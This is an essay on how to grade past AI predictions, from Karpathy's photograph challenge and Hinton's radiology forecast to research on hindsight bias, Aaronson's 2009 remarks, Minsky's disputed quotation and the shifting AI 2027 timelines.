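Karpathy said, correctly, that existing systems were nowhere near understanding such a scene. The best of them put one label on a whole image or drew boxes around objects. Separate programs estimated a person's pose or recognised an action, and these only partly worked. He also said that the field was "very, very far" from the goal, but didn't say how many years away it was. Finally, he doubted that much more data and a cleverer learning algorithm would be enough, and thought that a computer might need a body and years of experience of the world.

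In May 2022 a researcher at Google's sister company DeepMind tried the photograph on a system called Flamingo. *Flamingo* (Azerbayev, 2023), a Yale lecture that named the photograph "Karpathy's CV Challenge", explains how the system worked. It combined two separately trained parts. One turned a picture into lists of numbers, and the other was a language model that DeepMind had trained on text and left unchanged. The researchers inserted new layers between the language model's own so that it could use the picture's numbers as it produced each word. They trained these layers on web pages that mixed text with images and on about 1.8 billion captioned images and videos.

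Karpathy called the demonstration "not exactly convincing, but cute", according to the news site The Decoder. Some answers were wrong, the questions guided the system heavily, and it wasn't clear that Flamingo had got the joke, but he thought it was on track to get it. In September 2023, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-4 that accepted images. *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes* reported that this version read a pole full of parking signs and correctly told a user when he could park there, although people had picked out such examples because they were impressive.

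*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), a more careful test from the same period, found a large gap between people and machines on cartoons from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. Given a cartoon and five captions, people picked the one that belonged to it 94% of the time, while the best model that worked from the image did so 62% of the time. When GPT-4 explained the joke from a written description of the cartoon, judges still preferred a person's explanation in more than two-thirds of comparisons. These models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how current systems handle humour. But they show that a good answer about one famous photograph was weak evidence of a general sense of humour.

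The photograph has also become a poor test because Karpathy's essay explains the joke step by step, and a model trained on web pages may simply have read the answer. The essay could also mislead a model. Karpathy begins his list by placing the people in a hallway, but according to the White House caption, reprinted in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”* (Eversberg, 2024), they are in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas. A model that answered "a hallway" would agree with the essay and be wrong.

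So the photograph is now outdated, or close to it, as an example of what AI can't do, and the tests and training tricks Karpathy listed come from 2012 vision research. "Very, very far" had no deadline, so a gap of ten or eleven years doesn't prove it wrong, although many readers probably took it to mean longer.

A speaker who assumes a method isn't wrong just because researchers later drop it, but later systems can refute a claim that the method is necessary. Karpathy wrote that computers "may also need embodiment", and then called years of interaction with the world the only way to build machines that interpret scenes as people do. Models without bodies now interpret many scenes well, so this looks mostly wrong, even allowing for the "may". He was closer to the truth in saying that getting the right training data in the right form would be a central problem.

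An earlier post by Karpathy contains a much clearer error than his essay about the scale. In 2011 he sorted pictures by hand from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. The best program he discussed scored 80%. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* he concluded that it would be hard to do better, though about 85–90% might be possible, depending on how wrong he was about the lack of training data. In 2015 he added a note that the best programs had reached 95% and that his prediction was "way off".

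### Reading scans and employing radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, made perhaps the best-known failed prediction in recent AI. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he spoke in 2016 at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, where he compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

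The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his recommendation, and it helps to split the prediction as well. That gives three parts, each of which could be right or wrong independently: a forecast of how well machines would read images, an implied forecast of whether radiologists would have work, and a recommendation that people stop training radiologists.

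The forecast about images is hard to resolve because Hinton didn't say which scans he meant or what would count as doing better. In early 2020 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a program had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer on mammograms. That was within five years, but it was only one of the very many tasks radiologists perform. In 2023 GPT-4 with vision proposed the correct diagnosis from a head scan, but this was a single hand-picked case. Hinton was right if he meant only some tasks, but wrong if he meant that programs would read scans better than radiologists in general by 2021.

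The implied forecast about jobs has done much worse. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. That is growth of about 5% a year. The same article mentions an American College of Radiology forecast that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26% over the next thirty years, or less than 1% a year. Neither figure points to a collapse in the profession, though the Mayo Clinic is a large and unusually wealthy employer whose hiring may not be typical, and the College's figure is itself a prediction, about the supply of radiologists rather than the demand for them.

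A machine can read scans well without replacing radiologists, partly because they also do other work. According to a reply to the forum question *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, they carry out image-guided procedures, such as blocking a blood vessel, which are much harder to automate. If software makes each scan cheaper to read, doctors may also order more scans.

Hinton's advice depended on the forecast about jobs. Training a doctor takes many years, so a shortage caused by bad advice in 2016 would appear only in the 2020s. Some students seem to have listened. A second-year resident physician wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

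In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. He deserves credit for the correction, but a grader should judge what he said in 2016. If he meant only image analysis, his advice to stop training radiologists was a mistake.

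### Spaghetti as a yardstick

Some famous clips contain no forecast. In March 2023 a Reddit user posted a short video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, made with ModelScope, an early program that generated video from a text description. Smith's face kept changing shape, and the noodles merged with his hands and mouth. In February 2024 Smith posted a joke comparison in which the supposed latest AI video was really footage of him eating spaghetti. When Google released its video model Veo 3 in May 2025, people remade the scene again. The man now looked convincing and the clip had sound, but the spaghetti made a crunching noise.

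The original clip looks dated only because the system that made it is obsolete. It is still a fair sample of what a free program could do in early 2023. Any forecast that people associate with it comes from whoever shared it. One person may have posted it in 2023 to argue that AI video would never be usable, and another to argue that it would be usable within two years. The remakes are evidence against the first forecast and for the second.

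Remaking the same scene with each new system usefully keeps the task fixed, but the comparison is loose. People can generate twenty versions and post the best one, and nobody records how many they threw away. A few seconds of a man eating also don't show whether a system can keep a character's face the same for ten minutes or follow a director's instructions. The sequence is good evidence that short clips became far more realistic in about two years, but it doesn't support much beyond that.

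### Which clips come back

People tend to share old clips of confident predictions that turned out either spectacularly wrong, which is funny, or spectacularly right, which is eerie. They rarely share a reasonable prediction like "AI will probably improve at some things, and I'm unsure how fast," however well it holds up.

Suppose 1,000 people each record a forecast about AI, and 900 of the forecasts are moderate while 100 are extreme in one direction or the other. If viewers later repost 1% of the moderate clips and 20% of the extreme ones, 9 moderate clips and 20 extreme clips will circulate. Extreme forecasts make up a tenth of the recordings but more than two-thirds of the clips in circulation. A viewer who concludes from those clips that everyone back then was either naive or hysterical would be wrong about most of the 1,000 forecasters.

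Some of this selection happens when people first make forecasts. Taylor found that the predictions she graded for 2025 had mostly overestimated progress, but cautioned that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. More selection happens once people know the outcome, because they look for enthusiasts after a missed deadline and, after a breakthrough, for sceptics who said it couldn't happen. The same 1,000 forecasts can therefore make past forecasters look overexcited one year and short-sighted the next. Famous quotations pose a similar problem for people compiling lists of old predictions to grade.

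People also shorten clips as they share them. The Decoder describes the video of Hinton's radiology remark as widely shared, and some retellings leave out his qualification that it "might be 10 years." The New Republic included it, but Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, ends its quotation at the five-year estimate. The archive gives the predicted arrival as 2021 and lists the case as closed.

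The missing sentence affects how the prediction should be graded. The person who asked about Hinton's predictions on the forum included the ten years and set the deadline at November 2026, which is still a few weeks away as of October 2026. The prediction will probably fail by then too, at least under the forum's interpretation, which requires software to be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from legal requirements. But someone who has seen only the trimmed quotation can't tell that the prediction could be graded "probably wrong by late 2026" instead of "wrong by 2021".

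Viewers can partly protect themselves by finding the full recording and watching a few minutes before and after the famous line. In a long recording, such as the 2009 conversation between Scott Aaronson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, they can at least hear which remarks the speakers hedged. Checking the context doesn't help with recordings that nobody reposted.

### Reading one video sentence by sentence

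On 13 August 2014 the YouTube educator CGP Grey released *Humans Need Not Apply*, a fifteen-minute video about automation. It had 1.5 million views within days, according to Fortune (2014). Grey argued that earlier machines had replaced muscles and that new ones, which he called "mechanical minds" (Vice, 2014), would replace much of the thinking that people do for a living. He compared workers to horses, which engines had put out of work permanently.

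Some people were skeptical at the time. ocherdraco (2014) started a discussion on the website MetaFilter, *This stuff isn't science fiction. The robots are here right now*, on the day Grey's video was released. One of the first people to reply found it comical to equate a person's creative potential with a horse's, and another asked why this time would be different from earlier predictions of a machine economy. Grey's central forecast has no deadline. Most working-age people still have jobs twelve years later, which is evidence against a fast version of the forecast but doesn't settle whether a slow version is right.

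The title of that discussion is a line from the video, and Fortune quoted a passage about the stock market. These two quotations include enough of Grey's wording to sort it sentence by sentence.

1. "The robots are here right now." The claim was true in 2014 and still is, but the systems are obsolete. One robot that Grey showed was Baxter, a two-armed factory machine from a company that Rodney Brooks had co-founded. The company closed in 2018.
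2. In many ways, the stock market "is no longer a human endeavor". This holds up, helped by "in many ways".
3. The market is "mostly bots that taught themselves to trade stocks". The vocabulary is old, since many people would now say "algorithms" or "AI agents". The claim was also doubtful from the start. Programs did a large share of the trading in 2014, but people had written the rules for many of them. This is a false claim about the present, so the passing years didn't cause the problem.
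4. These bots decide what to buy and sell "on their own", instead of carrying out what their human controllers want. This was an exaggeration in 2014. A program may choose each trade, but the firm's staff decide what it may trade and how much it may lose.
5. The floor of the New York Stock Exchange is "largely a TV set". This has aged very well. In March 2020 the exchange closed its floor for two months because of the pandemic, and trading continued electronically.

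None of these sentences contains an example that later progress has overtaken. Grey wanted to show what machines could already do, so he had no reason to pick a task beyond them. Sceptics tend to name hard tasks, which machines may later master. The machines that enthusiasts tend to show also become obsolete, but a sceptical video can look foolish sooner, even if both speakers forecast equally well.

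Grey also presented self-driving cars as a technology that already worked, which was generous in 2014, when test cars had a person ready to take over. A few years later AI4K12's *Humans Need Not Apply*, a page for schoolteachers, called the video "only a little dated" and added that self-driving taxis still had human safety drivers. Several American cities now have taxis with nobody at the wheel, so the page's correction is now more dated than Grey's claim.

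## How knowing the outcome distorts the grade

Anyone grading a twelve-year-old video like *Humans Need Not Apply* already knows how things turned out. This helps the grader decide whether a claim came true, but makes it harder to judge whether the claim was reasonable. To judge that, the grader has to work out how likely an event looked to people who didn't yet know the outcome. Psychologists have tested how well people do this for about fifty years. On average, people overestimate how likely the known outcome looked beforehand. This error, called hindsight bias, is usually modest but hard to remove.

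### A war with four endings

For his experiments on hindsight, Baruch Fischhoff, then a doctoral student in Jerusalem, wanted events that readers could reason about without knowing the outcome. One was the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He published the experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

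Students read about 150 words on the war. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains that suited their raids, while the older British commanders were used to the plains. One group then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with a sentence added to say which outcome had really happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of them read something false. All four groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

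Students who read that the British had won, which was true, gave a British victory a 57% chance, compared with 34% from students who read no ending. The false endings had a similar effect, as the first two columns of figures show.

| Supposed outcome | Average from students who read no ending | Average from students who read this ending | Second experiment: no ending | Second experiment: read this ending, tried to ignore it |
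|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% | 29% | 30% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% | 24% | 22% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% | 35% | 32% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% | 12% | 21% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which gave him 24 comparisons in all. In every one, students who read about an outcome thought it was more likely than students who read no ending did. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

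The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among students who thought the Gurkhas had won.

The students may not have been mistaken, because an outcome is some evidence of how likely it was. So in a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. Doing this perfectly would mean giving the same answers as students who had read no ending, but the endings still raised the probabilities by 9.2 points on average. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the ending, which is close to what a grader of old forecasts does. The average shift was 8.7 points.

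People usually retell the Gurkha war example, but the bias was much weaker in it than in the other three events in the second experiment, as the last two columns show. Two of the war's four endings even seemed slightly less likely to the students who had read them. Fischhoff put this down to chance, which is plausible with only 15 to 20 students in each group.

### Remembering a forecast about Nixon

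People also misremember their own forecasts, as Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) found in *I Knew It Would Happen*. Before President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972 and the Soviet Union that May, Israeli students estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once or the two superpowers agreeing to a joint space programme. They didn't know that a memory test would follow.

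After the trip, the students received the same list in a different order and tried to give the same probabilities as before. If they couldn't remember a number, they gave the one they thought they would have given. Then they marked which events they believed had happened.

Fischhoff and Beyth counted a student as biased if more of the student's answers had shifted towards the outcome than away from it. For events that the students believed had happened, 67% were biased after about two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Random errors would have made about half of the students count as biased, so these figures should be compared with 50%. The increase over time could just about be due to chance. For events that the students believed had *not* happened, only 57% were biased, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

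The shifts could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers, and it implies that a student who gave an event a 30% chance would, after it happened, remember giving it about 65%. This figure is rough because few events that seemed unlikely beforehand took place.

Forecasters who misremember in this way will also underestimate how often events surprised them. The students believed that 10% of the events they had given a 0% chance had happened. But going by the probabilities they remembered, almost nothing had surprised them, so they had little reason to forecast differently next time.

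### How large the bias is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined the results of 122 such studies in a *meta-analysis*, *The hindsight bias*, and found an average correlation of 0.17, which they called small. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of anywhere from none to about a quarter of people, depending on the task.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average effect, *d*, of 0.39. *d* is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the usual spread of answers within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it do. The 1991 correlation converts to a *d* of about 0.35, so the two analyses roughly agree.

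Popular accounts can make the bias sound bigger than this. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* claims that people who know an answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was, which overstates the effect found in the average study.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues closely copied two classic experiments, including Fischhoff's second, in which people try to ignore the outcome. In their copy of that experiment, which had 890 participants, the effect was 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replication attempts. But in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference and a combined effect of only 0.12. They had *preregistered* the study, meaning they recorded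 their plan before collecting data. FORRT also lists a failed attempt from 2024. Both failed attempts also examined depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent.

The bias is probably real on average, but its size varies a lot between experiments, so a grader can't correct for it by taking ten points off every probability that seems obvious in retrospect.

None of these experiments measured hindsight bias on AI forecasts, so applying their results to AI is an inference. The bias could be larger for AI, because people look back over years instead of months. It could also be smaller, because Guilbault and colleagues found weaker effects for real events than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Carlini planned to send emails each January from 2026 to 2030 reminding the people who filled in his AI questionnaire of their answers. If he first asked them what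 they remembered answering, he could easily test for the bias directly, as the Nixon experiment did.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three parts. People can misremember what they predicted ("I said it would happen"), believe the event was bound to happen ("It had to happen"), or believe they personally could have predicted it ("I knew it would happen"). The evidence that these parts are separate is still limited, but the division is useful because each part needs a different check.

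Misremembering is the easiest distortion to check. A programmer who thought in 2019 that no machine would write working code in his lifetime may now remember having been "a bit sceptical". If he wrote an email about it at the time, he can check his memory against it. Carlini points out that people also forget the opposite mistake, expecting AI to easily master things that it still hasn't.

Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias grows when people can tell a coherent story about why something happened. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people accept that the future could branch in many ways but see the past as one or two causes leading to one result. In the simple, popular story of recent AI, companies trained bigger neural networks on more text with more computing power, so the networks got better. All of this happened, but in 2010 nobody had shown that the improvement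 would continue through so many increases in size. If it had stopped halfway, an equally simple story would now explain why.

People who believe they could have seen an event coming are making a claim about their own ability. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people watched a video about a couple, heard that one of the two had been unfaithful, and guessed which. Those who were then told they had guessed correctly later rated themselves as better at understanding other people in general. Someone who guessed in 2021 that chatbots would soon take off could similarly decide, from that one success, that he's good at forecasting AI.

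One person can show some of these parts without the others. A researcher may correctly remember that she gave something a 5% chance, yet now feel that it was inevitable and that she was foolish not to see it. She may then judge herself too harshly.

### What helps a grader

Graders can't rely on trying to ignore the outcome. When Fischhoff's students tried, the average shift fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

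A written record solves the memory problem as long as somebody looks at it, but making a forecast isn't enough to prevent the bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts about Nixon's trips what they would have predicted, and these students were about as biased as those who tried to recall forecasts they had made.

The best-known remedy for the other two parts of the bias is to *consider the opposite*, which means explaining how something else could have happened. In a study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Some first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might be true, which reduced their hindsight bias but didn't eliminate it.

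The remedy can backfire if people try to think of too many alternatives. People who have to list ten ways things could have gone differently find it difficult, and may take the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs recommend two or three alternatives. Alternatives that all depend on one missed step can also backfire. Thinking "If he had read the right papers, he would have known" makes the outcome look more predictable.

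Roese and Vohs say that considering the opposite consistently reduces hindsight bias. But a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Both findings could be right if considering the opposite works and most other remedies don't, since the meta-analysis covered attempts of any kind. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to expect too much from such remedies. Expertise may not protect people either. A 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among people familiar with a task, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no difference.

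Someone grading a sceptical forecast from 2009 could start by writing down two ways AI might have stalled. For example, neural networks might have stopped improving as they grew, or computing power might have stayed too expensive. Reading articles from 2009 would also help, but the grader would have to avoid favouring the few that now look prophetic. People who know the outcome easily decide that one fact mattered all along, as Fischhoff's students did.

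### "Thousands of years"

In 2009 Yudkowsky recorded a video conversation with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies quantum computing theory, about when machines might surpass people. Aaronson knew of no principle that ruled this out, but he said he was so unsure of the timing that his "uncertainty was in the exponent". For all he knew, it could take thousands of years. Yudkowsky was incredulous, and Aaronson repeated the claim.

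In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, people on Twitter who expect AI to end in disaster shared the clip again to ridicule him. He replied with a blog post, *On being wrong about AI* (Aaronson, 2023), in which he agreed that he had been wrong not to think more seriously about AI transforming civilisation within the next decade. He also wrote that he had performed poorly in the conversation and had known it at the time.

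Events may not have refuted what he said in 2009. He gave a range, and people still argue about whether any system has reached human level. The clip looks bad because chatbots arrived much sooner than "thousands of years" suggests, but a good chatbot isn't the same as superhuman AI. If by "the next decade" he meant the ten years after 2009, he's also a little hard on himself, since ChatGPT came out thirteen years after the conversation.

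A calculation shows how much a phrase like "uncertainty in the exponent" leaves open. The numbers are an illustration and not Aaronson's stated view. Suppose that someone in 2009 was sure that human-level AI would take between 10 and 10,000 years, and gave equal weight to each factor of ten: a third to 10–100 years, a third to 100–1,000 and a third to 1,000–10,000. The chance of it arriving within 20 years is the share of the range, measured in powers of ten, that lies between 10 and 20:

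(log₁₀ 20 − log₁₀ 10) / (log₁₀ 10,000 − log₁₀ 10) = log₁₀ 2 / 3 ≈ 0.10

This person thinks it's quite plausible that human-level AI will take thousands of years, but also gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2029. Viewers who hear only "thousands of years" would not guess that 10% chance. The forecast's median is about 316 years, far longer than the researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected.

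The result depends heavily on where the range starts. If it starts at 1 year instead of 10, the chance within 20 years rises to about 33%. If it starts at 100 years, the chance is zero. A forecaster with the first range takes near-term AI seriously and one with the second rules it out, yet both could say that their uncertainty is in the exponent. A fair grade for Aaronson would depend on the probability he gave to the near term, which the phrase doesn't specify.

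### His defences

Aaronson listed six points that he would make if he were to defend his past self. They vary a lot in strength.

First, Aaronson argued that Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen how AI would advance either. As he remembers it, Yudkowsky thought somebody would discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, but researchers mostly made neural networks bigger. If so, this is a good reason not to treat Yudkowsky as a prophet. One reader commented that Aaronson had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. But the two were arguing about how long AI would take, and Yudkowsky's mistake about the method doesn't make "thousands of years" a better answer.

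His second defence was that hardly anyone foresaw the boom, and that most AI experts didn't either. A forecast is easier to excuse if well-informed people at the time shared it. Several specialists supported him in the comments. Ernie Davis wrote that he hadn't foreseen the boom in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. Misha Belkin wrote that researchers had thought they understood the theory of machine learning reasonably well, and that it suggested no method could produce such progress in the foreseeable future. These are recollections from 2023 by people who chose to reply to a sympathetic post, so they're weaker evidence than a survey from 2009 would be, but they still count against the idea that everyone could see the boom coming.

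Aaronson added that the few people who were right, notably the inventor Ray Kurzweil, made other predictions so absurdly precise that they couldn't have had a sound method. This argument is less convincing, because someone can be overconfident about an exact year and still have a better rough estimate than everyone else. In a comment signed with his name, Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, said he found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic but admitted that many earlier ones had proved accurate, and certainly more accurate than his own. He said he had leaned towards Kurzweil's side over time.

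Aaronson's third point was that even now he knows of no principle from which he should have predicted what happened. Researchers still can't explain deep learning well enough to say which abilities will appear at which model size. His point is a strong answer to anyone who thinks he should have predicted ChatGPT. It's a weaker answer to the complaint that he gave too little thought to rapid progress in general, because he also had no principle for expecting progress to take thousands of years, and nobody needs one to give an uncertain event a 10% or 20% chance.

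The fourth defence was that he changed his mind once he saw the evidence. During the pandemic he became convinced that a revolution in AI was imminent, and he took a job at OpenAI to work on AI safety. He didn't invent reasons why the new systems didn't count, though people ridiculed him for taking them seriously. This is to his credit and a good reason to listen to him in future, but it has no bearing on whether his 2009 estimate was reasonable.

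His fifth point was that AI's direction was still unclear. Many of his colleagues expected language models to plateau soon, as companies ran out of internet text for training, and he didn't know if they were right. This was a fair reason to delay a final verdict in 2023, but it has weakened since, because benchmark scores were still rising steeply in 2026. It also never addressed the mistake he had admitted, which was failing to take the possibility of fast change seriously.

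He added the last defence afterwards, and it partly weakens his case. In 2014 he thought that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet should produce something much better than the chatbots that existed then. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it, and assumed they had a good reason not to. If an outsider could think of this in 2014, the boom was a little more foreseeable than he suggests in his third defence. But that was five years after the conversation, so it is weak evidence of what he could have known in 2009.

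Together, the second and third defences make a good case that he had no reason to expect the boom to come when it did, but they don't justify treating it as too remote to think about.

### Where he put the burden of proof

Aaronson believed he was being radically uncertain in 2009, because no trend reliably pointed to human-level AI by a particular date. With hindsight, he thought he had been wrong to place the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change and not on those who predicted none. He concluded that nobody should use ignorance as an excuse to assume, in practice, that everything will stay basically the same.

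The imaginary forecaster who gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 made no arithmetic error. But if she never thinks about what she would do in that case, she is in practice treating 10% as zero, whereas people who see a 10% chance of a house fire still buy insurance.

Aaronson drew his lesson from a case in which the dramatic change happened. If neural networks had stalled in 2015, people might be sharing clips of Yudkowsky instead, and the obvious lesson would be to demand more proof from people who predict revolutions. Herbert Simon's audience in 1957 would have been right to demand it. The part of Aaronson's lesson that holds in both cases is that a forecast of no change needs a probability and reasons like any other forecast.

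### Excusing too much

A grader who worries about hindsight bias can overcorrect and forgive everything, and forecasters will often encourage this. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who feel responsible for a bad result tend to say they never could have seen it coming, while people who merely watched tend to say they just knew. If so, a forecaster and his critics will bias the grade in opposite directions, each toward the judgment that makes them feel better.

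In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book about how well political experts forecast, Philip Tetlock listed the defences that experts use when their predictions fail. Three of them are common in arguments about AI, and each is sometimes legitimate.

The defence "I was almost right" is reasonable if there's a measure of closeness that the forecaster didn't choose afterwards. Someone who predicted that a system would score 90% on a benchmark by December, and saw it score 89%, was wrong but clearly knew something. Someone who claims that AI "nearly" replaced translators has no such measure. Narrow successes need the same treatment as narrow failures. Suppose that five of a forecaster's ten predictions came true, two of them only just, and that two of the five failures were near misses. If he counts the near misses as successes, his record improves to seven out of ten. If he also counts the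 narrow successes as failures, it goes back to five.

"Only the timing was off" is a fair defence if the forecaster gave a range of dates and the event fell within it, or if the error is small compared with the predicted wait. It's a poor defence of Simon's chess prediction, which was off by thirty years. It doesn't help Geoffrey Hinton much either, since the timing of his forecast about radiologists mattered a lot to students choosing a career. Anyone who uses this defence should give a new deadline, since a prediction that AI will *eventually* do something can never be proved wrong.

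**"An outside shock got in the way."** Suppose a company forecast in 2019 that it would open a driverless taxi service by the end of 2020, and the pandemic then stopped its road tests. The pandemic is a valid excuse for missing the date if the project was on schedule before it. It's a weaker excuse for having been 95% confident, because that left only a 5% chance for everything that could go wrong, including events nobody could name in advance. Chip shortages, lawsuits and new regulations are even weaker excuses, because they're a normal part of developing AI and forecasters should allow for them. If a shock can excuse a failure, then a forecaster whose prediction came true only through unexpected luck should get less credit.

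People who warn about dangerous AI also defend themselves by saying it's better to warn too early than too late. That can be a good reason to speak, but it doesn't justify stating a higher probability than they believe.

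## Recovering what was predicted and deciding whether it happened

A grader has to work out what was predicted and decide whether it happened before weighing the forecaster's excuses. Two careful graders can disagree at several points in this process and give the same forecasts very different grades.

### Which forecasts the grader collects

Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reviewed about sixty years of AI predictions in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much hype the best-known predictions of those years contained. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems,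 programs that gave advice in one narrow field. People who think researchers promised human-level AI in every decade are conflating a few early predictions with a later boom that had much more modest aims.

Muehlhauser also looked at a collection of dated forecasts that other researchers had gathered and graphed. The sample was less broad than it looked, because about a third of the forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Friends who read each other's work tend to reach similar dates, so a grader learns less from ten of their forecasts than from ten made by strangers.

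Collections of old predictions leave out people who never said anything checkable. Suppose one columnist makes ten dated predictions about AI and gets six right, while another writes only that AI is "overhyped" and that "serious challenges remain". Critics can quote four errors by the first columnist and none by the second. A grader can at least record that the second columnist has no track record, so that readers don't mistake her lack of errors for accuracy.

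A grader can avoid picking only famous predictions by setting a rule for which ones to collect before looking at the outcomes, such as including every prediction in one book or annual report. The sample may still be unrepresentative, because people who publish long lists of predictions may be bolder than their colleagues.

### A quotation that its speaker denied

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level a few months later. The latest deadline for average human intelligence was 1978, so if Minsky said this, it was among the worst failed predictions in the history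 of AI.

Minsky vehemently denied saying it, according to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of the field. His denial is some evidence, but people misremember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were, as the students who made predictions about Nixon's trips did. Darrach also wrote that he had checked the timetable with other researchers, many of whom thought it somewhat optimistic and asked for fifteen years. But Darrach was not a cautious reporter. He claimed that Shakey, a robot that needed specially prepared rooms, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth if it had the right equipment.

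A grader probably can't settle who was right, and should mark the quotation as disputed. But Minsky made a similar prediction under his own name in a 1967 textbook, where he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation is perhaps 25 or 30 years, so this prediction also failed. Minsky was too optimistic whether or not the disputed quotation is accurate, but how badly he missed depends heavily on it.

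### What the authors of AI 2027 expected

Even an authentic text can mislead a grader about what its author believed. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story in which AI takes over nearly all programming early in 2027 and far surpasses people at every intellectual task by the end of that year. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

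Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained how the gap arose in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. When the team began writing, the story's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The year in the title therefore partly reflects what Kokotajlo thought when the project started.

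The medians have moved in both directions since then.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo: 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: around the end of 2028 |
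| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors of the update: probably during 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman coder is slightly stronger, and a superhuman AI researcher must also be able to replace the company's human researchers. Anyone comparing two rows of the table has to check that they refer to the same milestone, because a delay reported in the news can be partly a change of milestone. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 retold a *Guardian* article in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, whose headline begins "The end is coming later". It contrasted 2027, the old most likely year for automated programming, with a new estimate in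 the early 2030s. It also quoted Kokotajlo's reply that the team's estimates were already later than 2027 when the team published.

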